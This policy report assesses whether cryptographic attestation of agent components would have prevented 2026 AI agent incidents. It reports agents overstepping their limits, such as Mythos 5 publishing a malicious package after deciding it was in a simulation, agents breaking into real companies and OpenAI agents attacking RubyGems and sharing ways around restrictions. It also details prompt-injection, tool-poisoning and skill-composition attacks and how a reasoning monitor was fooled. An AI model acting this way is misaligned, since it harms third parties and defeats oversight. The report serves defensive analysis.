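The package was malicious, but nobody had altered it or swapped it for another. Its name had been unclaimed, so there was no rightful publisher to compare it with, and a valid signature would have shown only that a new account had published it. A system that accepted packages only from known publishers would have blocked it, but the scanner could hardly adopt that rule because its job is to run unfamiliar packages, so it needed better isolation.

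The component mandate would also have applied to the wrong party. It covers what an agent invokes, but in this incident the agent was the publisher, and the people harmed were those who installed what it published. Mythos 5's connection to PyPI would have passed attestation because it had reached the real registry.

Mythos 5 misread this kind of evidence. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities that vouched for its connections. A mandate should therefore leave verification to a separate program, not to the model. But correctly identifying the site as PyPI would not have given that program a reason to stop the upload.

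The other incidents did not involve a package registry, as far as Anthropic's accounts show:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. Four runs reached the same company, and Anthropic described the database access, to several hundred rows of production data, as the most serious impact of the three incidents it had found by July.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with basic, well-known techniques. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.
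- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In these cases, a check would have confirmed that the agent had reached a real company's genuine site. It would not have shown whether the agent had permission to attack that site, because records of origin don't contain that information. The prompts did not state which systems were in scope either.

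Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. In its tests, its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the first three incidents. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Attestation has the advantage that a model's arguments cannot change the result of a hash comparison, but in this case all the hashes would have been correct.

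### The RubyGems uploads and the Medicare portal

RubyGems, the main package registry for the Ruby programming language, received a flood of more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May 2026. The maintainers suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages as malicious. In September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the uploads to a group of OpenAI agents.

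Their evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as their author. A detection tool classified the packages it examined as entirely AI-generated. The agents also used the same retrieval methods as a group of agents that took over a German wiki in May, and the packages uploaded in June fetched 49 of the same files. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the findings, considers the overlap with the wiki the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI has confirmed that it ran the wiki agents.

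OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*) and was looking into the findings (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). But an agent can use harmful methods to carry out a benign task. According to the security company Socket, many of the packages gathered public council documents from London boroughs such as Lambeth and Southwark and stored them on RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues also found attempts to steal users' access keys through a flaw in the RubyGems server. They had only the public packages, not the agents' reasoning, and do not know whether the attempts succeeded.

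These packages did not impersonate or replace other software. The Hacker News reported Socket's finding that many had few or no downloads and did not appear designed to compromise large numbers of developers. The target seems to have been RubyGems itself, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*.

One outside service, RubyDoc.info, did run the agents' code. It builds documentation for Ruby packages automatically, and the agents abused that process to make its machines fetch web pages for them. If RubyDoc had refused packages without a provenance record from an approved build platform, it would have blocked this route, but it would also have excluded every volunteer who publishes packages by hand. The component mandate would not have applied to RubyDoc, because it is an ordinary program and not an AI agent.

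Checks on publishers' accounts would have had little effect, because the agents had found a way around RubyGems' email confirmation and could create accounts in bulk. A signature would have identified only a throwaway account. The maintainers dealt with the flood by closing registration and planned tighter limits on how quickly anyone could create accounts.

The Medicare incident has even less to do with components. Vuksan writes that in June an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, and that the agency that runs the portal did not learn of it until 10 September. Nobody has reported that the portal, the model or any tool was fake. If the agent had checked the portal, it would have confirmed that it had reached the right government website.

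A rule about identifying agents might have been more useful. If the portal had required each agent to prove who operated it, the agency could have refused the agent or at least traced it before September. The Stop Rogue AI Act aims at this kind of identification, but it would not have bound an Australian agency.

### Hostile components that agents chose

In those cases, the agents did most of the harm with genuine software. PromptMink fits the mandate better because a coding agent accepted a hostile component. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, traced the case to a 28 February change to the code of a cryptocurrency trading agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus, working as the coding agent, co-authored the change, which added a package for launching crypto tokens. That package contained no malicious code, but it loaded a second, malicious package that collected secrets from the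 machine, including those that gave access to users' wallets.

Pezo, a researcher at ReversingLabs, links the campaign to a North Korean group. Over seven months he and his colleagues found more than 300 versions of 60 packages. These figures reflect the attackers' persistence but don't measure how many people or agents installed the packages. Pezo suspects that the real targets were coding agents, because the packages had elaborate documentation praising how well the packages worked. He found two projects that had used the bait package, both involving AI agents. He also notes that attackers can test such a lure on a coding agent before publishing it, which they cannot easily do with a particular human developer.

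Signature and hash checks would have passed, because each package was exactly what its publisher had made and the publisher could have signed all of them. The scope of "every component" also matters because the bait and payload were separate packages, and a rule limited to the packages an agent requests would have covered only the clean bait. When npm removed an early payload package on 7 October 2025, the group released the same code under a new name that day and then pointed the bait to it, so the bait kept whatever reputation it had earned.

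A list of accepted publishers could have stopped the installation, because the agent would have had to ask a person about an unknown publisher. The outcome would then have depended on that person, who would have been reading the same persuasive documentation. ReversingLabs recommends scanning the contents of every dependency, a service it sells. Scanning fits this case better than attestation, although the group kept changing how it hid the code after earlier versions were caught.

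Origin checks catch impersonation more easily. In September 2025, security researchers found that an npm package posing as the MCP server of Postmark, an email delivery service, was secretly copying users' emails to its developer. Early versions had worked normally, and the copying began with a later update. An operator who required Postmark's signature would have rejected the package from the start. An operator who had approved an early version by its hash would have blocked the update until someone reviewed it. But checking only that the same developer had published both versions would not have caught the change.

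A similar trick works with models. Someone uploaded a fake version of an OpenAI privacy model to Hugging Face with a copied description page. Its download counter reached 244,000, though that figure may have been inflated. Requiring a signature from OpenAI would have exposed the fake.

Hashing approved tool descriptions would also have exposed an attack demonstrated in a laboratory in 2025. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how a harmless-looking MCP server later rewrote its description to divert a user's WhatsApp messages.

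Skills account for the largest counts of hostile components. In early 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then listed on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the agent OpenClaw, and classed 341 (about 12%) as malicious. Nearly all of these appeared to come from one campaign. Around the same time the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace and, after human review, confirmed malicious content in 76 (about 2%). Snyk also reported that 13.4% had at least one critical security problem, but that category includes careless mistakes as well as attacks.

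The two malicious shares differ by a factor of six, so they are a poor basis for a general estimate. The companies searched different collections with different methods, and both sell security products. Neither count measures installations or harm. Malicious skills would make up a smaller share of the skills people use if they attracted few users, and a larger share if attackers inflated their rankings. The census of MCP servers mentioned earlier is no substitute, because a server with a low trust score is not necessarily hostile.

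Signing would have had a limited effect on the malicious skills, because their publishers could have signed them. It would have helped most against skills that imitated a known company's. To stop the rest, the marketplace or the operator would have needed a rule about which publishers to accept, or someone would have had to read the instructions.

### Hijacked releases, with and without provenance

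Provenance has its best chance of helping when attackers take over software that people already trust. Three recent hijackings of npm packages and an older Linux case show how it works and how it fails.

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, the developer tool also caught up in the May 2026 case described earlier. The code searched developers' machines for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and Gooding (2025) reported that it used the victims' own AI command-line tools to help. The attackers used a stolen token to publish directly to npm, bypassing Nx's official build service, so the malicious versions lacked the provenance records that official releases carried. A program that required a valid record from that service would have rejected them.

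The March 2026 Axios case followed the same pattern. Axios is a small library that huge numbers of JavaScript programs use to send web requests. Attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published releases that loaded a malicious dependency. The project's recent official releases had come from its automated build process with a provenance record attached. The malicious release in the same version line had no such record, so a strict check would again have blocked it.

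In both cases, the program doing the check would have needed to know that a record should exist. Many packages have never had one, so a tool that verifies records only when it finds them would have let the malicious versions through. A missing record is suspicious only if the checker knows that earlier versions had one. A mandate would remove the ambiguity by treating every missing record as a failure, but it would also block the many legitimate packages that lack one.

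In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised 403 versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI. Socket reported that the victims included TanStack, a popular set of libraries for building websites. The attackers got their code to run inside TanStack's own release process and used its permission to publish, rather than stealing a password and publishing from elsewhere. The malicious versions therefore carried valid provenance records that correctly named the repository and build service.

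If the invoice agent's PDF package were compromised in the same way, it would pass every check in the mandate. The signature would be genuine, the file would match its hash, and the build platform would be on any sensible list of approved signers. Inspecting the package's contents, or blocking the installation of anything published in the last few days, would have a better chance of catching it. A provenance record could still help afterwards by identifying the build run that produced the bad files, which would narrow the search for others.

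The oldest case, XZ Utils, shows what a patient attacker can do with legitimate authority. XZ Utils is a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, gained the trust of its overworked maintainer and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden back door that could have given the attacker access to many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Most of the affected Linux systems had not yet adopted the new versions.

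Jia Tan was authorized to make releases and signed them, so a signature check would have passed. Build provenance might have made the attack harder. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives that Jia Tan prepared but not in the public source repository. That mismatch could not have happened if users had accepted only archives that an independent platform had built from the repository. But Jia Tan could also change the repository and had already hidden other parts of the back door there, disguised as test files. If provenance had been required, Jia Tan would probably have put the remaining code in the repository too, where reviewers would have had a somewhat better chance of spotting it.

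Attackers have also begun to target agents' tools directly. Socket described an npm worm, SANDWORM_MODE, that steals secrets from automated build systems and tampers with developers' AI tools. Checking those tools against stored hashes of approved copies could reveal the tampering, unless the worm could also change the hashes.

### Did nearly all of the incidents run through the supply chain?

Vuksan claims that nearly all of the year's agent incidents, including all four of Anthropic's, ran through the software supply chain. Anthropic's own accounts contradict this for three of the four, in which the agents got in through weak passwords, exposed pages and similar openings. Vuksan's article also mentions the Medicare incident, but as an example of late disclosure.

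A slightly wider count gives ten incidents from 2026: the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's four, the RubyGems uploads, the German wiki, the Medicare portal, PromptMink and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during that test after the testers deliberately gave it access. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the wiki agents used a public forum to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

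Four of the ten incidents clearly passed through a registry or package: Hugging Face, the PyPI upload, RubyGems and PromptMink. Five apparently did not, and Anthropic's short description of the British test doesn't make its route clear. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate. Companies also decide which incidents to publish, and several of these came to light only because outsiders found them or another company's disclosure prompted a search. Still, "nearly all" is too strong, though "some of the worst" would be fair because the Hugging Face breach affected a platform that much of the AI industry depends on.

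The count also leaves out people who deliberately use agents to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. The operators were using the genuine Claude model, and attesting every component does not prevent someone from using an agent to commit crimes.

The fact that an incident passed through a registry is also weak evidence that attestation would have prevented the harm. In the Hugging Face, PyPI and RubyGems cases, the agents attacked the registry software or published their own packages, whereas the mandate governs the components that agents use. Only PromptMink involved a hostile package that an agent had chosen to use, and the attacker could easily have obtained a valid signature for it. Vuksan's evidence better supports protecting registries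 and package proxies more strongly, and inspecting what passes through them more closely, than requiring attestation.

### Verdicts

The verdicts below are this report's inferences from the published accounts. They assume that whoever ran the component had a working check, with reference values stored where the attacker could not change them.

| Case | Was a component false or altered? | Would a check at use have shown it? | Would it have blocked the harm? |
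|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (July 2026) | No, the package proxy was genuine but flawed | No | No |
| Substituted test image at OpenAI (July 2026) | Yes | Yes, with a hash or key from outside the proxy | Yes, although no harm is known to have followed |
| Mythos 5's PyPI package (disclosed July 2026) | No, it was malicious but authentic | Only that the publisher was unknown | Partly, for systems that refuse unknown publishers, but not for the scanner |
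| Anthropic's other three incidents (2026) | No | No | No |
| RubyGems uploads (May and June 2026) | No | Only that the publishers were unknown | Possibly at RubyDoc, but not the flood of uploads |
| Medicare portal (June 2026) | None reported | No | No |
| PromptMink (February 2026) | No, the packages were malicious but authentic | Only that the publishers were unknown | Possibly, if a person had refused the bait package |
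| Postmark impostor (September 2025) | Yes, it falsely used a company's name | Yes, if the operator expected Postmark's signature | Yes |
| Malicious ClawHub skills (early 2026) | Some imitated known tools | For the imitations, if the real maker signed its skills | Partly |
| Nx (August 2025) and Axios (March 2026) | Yes | Yes, because the expected provenance was missing | Yes, if the check refused packages without it |
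| TanStack (May 2026) | Yes, attackers had altered the releases | No, the provenance was valid | No |
| XZ Utils (2024) | Yes, a legitimate maintainer had altered it | Not by signature, perhaps by build provenance | Probably not, though the attack would have been harder to hide |

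## When every component is genuine and the agent still does harm

In the invoice example, a criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send a genuine email with hidden instructions for the agent to pay a new account and report the change as already confirmed. Every check in the component mandate still passes, because the harm comes from the instructions, not from a false or altered component.

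Several groups have measured how often agents obey text like this and which defences reduce the damage.

### Instructions planted in genuine content

An early test was AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent ordinary tasks and plants instructions in the material its tools return. As *SPA* (2026) explains, it measures utility, the share of tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Later studies kept both measures, but fixed sets of attacks date quickly. Attackers who adapt to a defence can often beat one that had scored a perfect 0%, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

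Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each agent had an everyday job, such as checking for urgent emails, and the attacker could write one part of something the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real ones work.

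A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards cut the second figure to 57.1%. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some test cases probably withstood every attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

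Newer models do better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the competition has run repeatedly since, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended payments. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. But *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services and gains from such findings, lists successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Training on more examples can also make agents easier to hijack, according to research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

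### Tool descriptions that change, and ones that mislead from the start

A tool's description reaches the model as text, so it too can carry instructions. Whether an integrity check helps depends on when the misleading text was added.

A firm can compare hashes to detect whether a tool's description has changed since approval, but it has to store the approved hash itself. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census that compared 37,160 successive updates to 8,900 MCP servers, reports that the registry it studied keeps no past versions of tool definitions, so nobody can look up a tool's earlier description there.

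If the description was already misleading when the firm approved it, the hash will match until the publisher changes the text.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measured how often agents obey hostile text from a server. Each test agent worked in a workspace containing a planted secret and connected to two servers, a benign one with five tools and a malicious one. The researchers checked whether the secret reached a machine they controlled. They tried 45 attacks, 26 of them in tool descriptions, on 18 models and 12 frameworks (libraries for building agents). Attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9% of those that gave a result.

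The runs counted as successful involved different degrees of harm. In 255 of them the secret reached the researchers' machine, and in another 487 the agent contacted the machine without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371 the agent made a call the attacker wanted but nothing reached the machine, often because the malicious tool was a dummy that sent nothing.

The choice of model affected failure rates far more than the choice of framework. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of runs and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%, while nine of the twelve frameworks fell between 23% and 26%. No framework inspected tool descriptions. Two had lower rates as a side effect of their design, one of them because it refused to register two tools with the same name. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still followed its instructions.

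According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. Shaikh and Montaruli's results are mixed. Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral's largest model did worse than its small one. All the attacks derived from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training.

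Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. They reported the weakness to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of the protocol's development kit replied that the program running the agent should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft said its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. A law could specify who has to store and compare the hashes, but it would be much harder to write one that settled whether a description is fair.

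*Weighing the Envelope* mentions a proposal to generate each tool's description from its code and ignore what the publisher wrote. That could work for a downloaded package but not for a payment service whose code the firm never sees.

A tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently without a change in version number. These changes may not have been malicious, but hashing the descriptions would have missed all seven. They propose recording a tool's answers while the operator trusts it, then secretly repeating some of the requests later and comparing the answers. In an experiment with substituted tools, this reduced corrupted tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. The method can't detect a tool that answers correctly but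 also sends a copy of the data elsewhere.

### Signing tested against isolation

Only one published experiment seems to compare signing directly with limits on what a tool can do. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 tool updates containing hidden code and signed them all with the key the agent's program expected. Every update did its advertised job. The researchers put unique markers in private documents such as salary sheets and board papers, and counted a leak whenever a marker reached someone without clearance for that document.

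One of the tools extracts text from scanned pages by sending them to an outside service that the user has approved. The doctored version keeps a salary sheet from an earlier job and sends it out with the next invoice. The salary sheet leaves the firm even though the tool's signature is valid and the destination is approved.

The researchers ran 51 such attacks three times each under six arrangements.

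| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from the expected publisher | 114 |
| Signature, plus sensitivity labels on each tool's replies | 108 |
| Signature and labels, plus limits on the files and destinations a tool can reach | 51 |
| All of these, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 |
| A fresh copy of the tool for every call, holding all of that call's data | 9 |
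| A separate copy for each group of destinations, holding only the data they may see | 0 |

Aun and colleagues designed the final arrangement themselves. Hidden code still runs, but the copy that connects to the text service never receives the salary sheet and so cannot leak it. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

Every attacker in the experiment held a valid key, so the 114 leaks don't measure the general value of signatures, which also catch substituted files and impostors. The leaks do show how little a signature adds once the publisher is hostile or compromised, as in the TanStack case. In a second set of 91 attacks, generated by a language model, limits on destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's machine but none of the 20 that used an approved destination.

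The zero result has limits. The same team wrote the attacks and the defence, and the detector could find only leaks in forms it could decode. Someone also has to label the documents and decide which destinations may receive them. The design addresses leaks but not harmful commands to a permitted service, so it would not stop the invoice agent from paying the wrong account through the genuine payment service. The experiment also does not cover prompt injection without hidden code, and no similar experiment appears to have compared signing with isolation for that problem.

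### Approved tools that are harmful together

Suppose the invoice agent has one tool that reads the mailbox and another that sends requests to any web address. Each is reasonable on its own, and a reviewer might approve both, but together they let the agent send the firm's mail to a stranger.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that flags anything that can both read files and send data over the network. Skill A can only read files and skill B can only send data, so each passes alone, but the policy flags them as a set. Checking each component separately therefore can't guarantee this kind of safety, and the paper cites Spera's formal proof of the general result.

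In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three ways that individually harmless skills can cause harm when combined. They counted harm only when something in the test environment changed.

- One skill finds a target and another acts on it. A skill that lists files might supply the name of a sensitive one to a skill that uploads. Harmful outcomes were close to zero when the skills ran alone and reached 33.6% when they ran together.
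- One skill vouches for something risky. After a security-review skill produced a favourable report, four of the five models went on to take the harmful step more than 96.5% of the time.
- An agent mistakes advice for permission. When a skill noted that a request "appears documented", for example, the agent might treat the note as approval. The rate of risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

Scanning skills one at a time does little to prevent harm from combining them. *CompoSkill* (2026) searched for harmful chains among skills that had each passed a scanner and got agents to follow such chains in up to 83.3% of tests.

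All these skills would satisfy a component mandate, since each is what its publisher made. The mandate could still be a useful starting point if it required a fixed list of tools for each session, because a reviewer could then examine the whole set. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and software can instantly check each pair against a rule about reading and sending. This check would catch the mailbox example but miss the favourable report and the mistaken permission, which depend on what one skill writes during a particular run.

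### Tracking where information came from

Another approach follows each piece of information through the agent's memory and into its actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the idea to rules that computer scientists devised in the 1970s to keep secret data out of public files. For agents, the main concern is usually the reverse, that untrusted data will steer privileged actions.

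*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) gives an example. An attacker emails an agent's owner a tip about a daily health check for the computer, with a web address in it. The agent summarises the email in its long-term memory. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up "that daily health-check we got the email about", and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address. The owner did ask for the job, and every component is genuine.

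Their design would intervene as follows.

1. Each item that reaches the agent gets a tag recording the channel, the person and the device it came from. The program that receives the item writes the tag, and the model cannot edit it.

2. Anything the agent makes from other items inherits all their tags:

   tags(new item) = tags(source 1) ∪ tags(source 2) ∪ …

   The rule covers the model's own text, so an attacker's address keeps its tag even if the model rewords the sentence around it.

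3. Before the agent does something with lasting or outside effects, such as sending a message or scheduling a job, a gate outside the model collects the tags of everything the model has had in view.

4. The gate allows the action if the owner trusts every source. Otherwise the owner has to approve that exact action on a separate device. The approval is tied to a hash of the action's details and works once.

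In the example, the memory note still carries the email's tag, so the gate holds the scheduled job. Maloyan and Namiot call the owner's approval an "attestation", a word that already has several other meanings. Here it means that the owner approved one action, and it has nothing to do with where a component came from.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that any action the gate lets through either drew only on trusted sources or had a fresh approval. The most demanding of the proof's seven assumptions is that every read and write passes through one of the system's ten control points, since the gate would not detect a skill that bypassed them. The published code passes 42 tests, and its working adapter covers five of the ten points. Maloyan and Namiot plan to measure how many attacks the gate stops and how much legitimate work it holds up, but have not yet done so. They did run a small trial of the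 alternative, warning the model that the email is untrusted, and the model still scheduled the attacker's job in 19 of 20 runs.

If the firm used such a gate, the new bank account number would carry the tags of the email and the supplier's web page, and the payment would wait for approval. The gate could also show the employee that the number came from an email, which an ordinary approval screen might not do.

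The method's weakness is that tags accumulate, which researchers call label creep. An invoice agent reads outside email all day, so almost everything it does soon carries an untrusted tag, and an employee who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests. *Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the tags of inputs that influenced a call. With one small model, it removed half of the unnecessary tags, at a miss rate of 3.9%.

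Researchers have tested some related systems. *APPA* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks on three models succeeded, while agents completed 64% to 77% of their tasks. In comparison runs with enforcement open, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded. *AGATE* (2026) found that origin checks based on comparing content are hard to get right when an agent rewords a value or legitimately reuses text.

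When the agent pays an invoice, component attestation uses a hash of the PDF package to show that the package is the one the firm approved. That hash is the same for every invoice. Tracking tags the account number to show whose information the agent is about to act on, and those tags differ from one invoice to the next.

Tracking still relies on sound components, because a tool can make the tags wrong. Aun and colleagues demonstrated this with the published code of CaMeL, a system that keeps an agent's plan separate from the data it reads. They gave it a tool that stored a private email during one call and returned it in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient. The operator had declared the tool free of side effects, and CaMeL did not check that declaration. A signature on the tool would have identified its publisher but would not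 have changed the result.

### What attestation adds in these cases

Supporters of a mandate can reply that attestation reduces the number of people in a position to mislead an agent. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, the attacker needs the victim to install a malicious server. An operator that accepts servers only from a few known publishers blocks this attack from everyone else. The attacker would then have to compromise an approved publisher, which is possible but takes more work than uploading a package. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend both signed tool definitions and lists of approved servers.

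The reply is much weaker for content. The contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition hid their instructions in emails, web pages and comments on code, which agents read because outsiders write them. The firm could tell its agent to check the sending domain and act only on invoices from suppliers already on file. That would stop strangers but not the criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox, and it would delay the first invoice from every new supplier.

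Attestation also helps after an incident, because investigators can usually tie a signed release to its publisher and test the exact file. Aun and colleagues used this to build a system that compares the requests different copies of a tool make. If a copy that can see protected data behaves differently, the system saves a record of about 7 kilobytes. Anyone with the signed release can rerun the record in about a third of a second and confirm that the protected data changed the request. For tools that behave predictably, this proves a violation without relying on the operator's account.

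In the tests, these alarms went off in only 12 of the 153 attack runs and in none of the harmless runs. Most attacks left no evidence because the hidden code had nothing to leak. Four doctored tools set off alarms, and there was proof against three of them.

Records about agents are poorer than records about software. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A firm with three agents on one key might not be able to tell which of them made a bad payment. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a model in which each hand-over between agents leaves a verifiable record, so an investigator could trace a job back to whoever started it.

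For the fraudulent invoice, good records would show which email the agent read, which account number it took from that email and which employee approved the payment. The records would lead to the supplier's mailbox but probably no further, since the criminal signed nothing. The firm also might not discover the fraud until the real supplier asked why it hadn't been paid, because hijacked agents in the competition often gave the user a normal-looking report.

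## What software bill of materials rules achieved in the United States

An investigator looking into a hijacked agent needs records that most firms do not keep. Since 2021 the US government has tried to obtain comparable records about ordinary software, mainly software bills of materials (SBOMs) and self-attestation forms. This is the closest thing so far to a test of a component mandate. Suppliers produced documents, but many were incomplete, and agencies often did little with them. In January 2026 the government dropped the main requirement. Nobody seems to have measured whether the requirement made any software safer.

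### From SolarWinds to the self-attestation form

In 2020 attackers used the build system of SolarWinds to add a back door to updates for Orion, the company's network monitoring software. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The attackers then broke into several federal agencies. *Software De-Simplified*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the government's self-attestation form to this attack and some smaller ones.

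An SBOM would not have exposed the back door, because the attackers hid it in SolarWinds' own code and a list of the product's third-party components would still have been accurate. The compromised updates also passed signature checks because their signatures were genuine. The attestation form is more relevant, since suppliers use it to state whether they build their software in a secure environment, but they can only report what they know. SolarWinds did not learn of the intrusion until December 2020, months after the first compromised update went out.

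President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 began the government's response, which took several steps.

| Date | Step | What it asked for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 | Federal rules on secure software, using SBOMs and suppliers' attestations | Still in force |
| July 2021 | Minimum elements for an SBOM | Seven data fields, including supplier, version and dependency relationships | Replaced in July 2026 |
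| September 2022 | Budget office memorandum M-22-18 | Agencies may use only software whose producer attests to secure practices | Rescinded in January 2026 |
| June 2023 | Memorandum M-23-16 | The same, with later deadlines and an exemption for free, public software | Rescinded in January 2026 |
| March 2024 | Common self-attestation form | One form for all agencies | Optional since January 2026 |
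| January 2025 | Executive Order 14144 | New procurement rules requiring machine-readable attestations | Mostly withdrawn in June 2025 by Executive Order 14306 |
| January 2026 | Memorandum M-26-05 | Each agency sets its own requirements | Current |
| July 2026 | Revised minimum elements | Seventeen data fields | Current, as guidance |

The United States never tried a government-wide SBOM requirement, although many accounts describe the 2021 order as one. It required a declaration about working practices and left SBOMs optional. M-22-18 only allowed agencies to ask for an SBOM, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, and the final form didn't mention SBOMs, as TechTarget's *CISA software supply chain security form omits SBOMs* reported. Federal Times' *Many software makers will miss Biden's cybersecurity deadline today* (2024), one of the accounts that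 describe a mandate, reported a survey by Lineaje, which sells supply-chain services, in which 84% of respondents, mostly software contractors, had not put SBOMs in place. Because SBOMs were optional, their poor state since then is not evidence that a binding rule fails.

On paper the declaration had a strong sanction. A producer that could not attest to a practice had to say so, describe how it was reducing the risk, and submit a plan to fix the problem. An agency that found the explanation unsatisfactory had to stop using the software. If no form arrived, the agency had to ask the budget office for an extension. Mondaq's *CISA opens repository for submission of software security attestation forms* puts the deadline for critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges, at three months after the form's approval, and the deadline for all other software at six months.

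Executive Order 14144, from the last days of the Biden administration, would have gone further. It called for procurement rules under which suppliers would send machine-readable attestations to CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion of the change among 12 officials from six federal agencies. The officials understood the new attestations as technical evidence that tracked provenance, and compared the existing form to inspecting a kitchen, which can be clean and still produce dangerous food. The order's direction was probably the closest any US rule came to cryptographic attestation of components. The Trump administration withdrew it after five months on the grounds that nobody had thought it through, but kept the existing form.

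### Why the budget office withdrew the duty

In one paragraph of M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave its reasons for ending the form requirement. It said the earlier memoranda had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", distracted agencies from working out requirements that suited their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware.

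No published study shows that the forms improved security, so the budget office's description of them as "unproven" is fair. But the office cited no study showing that they had failed, and it gave no figures for the burden.

SAFECode, an industry association for secure software development, "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme would already follow the practices, and the form asked only for a statement that it did. It complained instead that the form covered too few of the practices in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. It also valued having one form for the whole government, which gave agencies a common baseline without using scarce experts to write their own. Suppliers may now have to prepare a different package for each agency.

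The official estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes per form supports SAFECode's argument about the paperwork, but that argument is about companies that already had a security programme. The estimate doesn't include the cost of adopting the practices, which would fall hardest on a small supplier that had never had such a programme.

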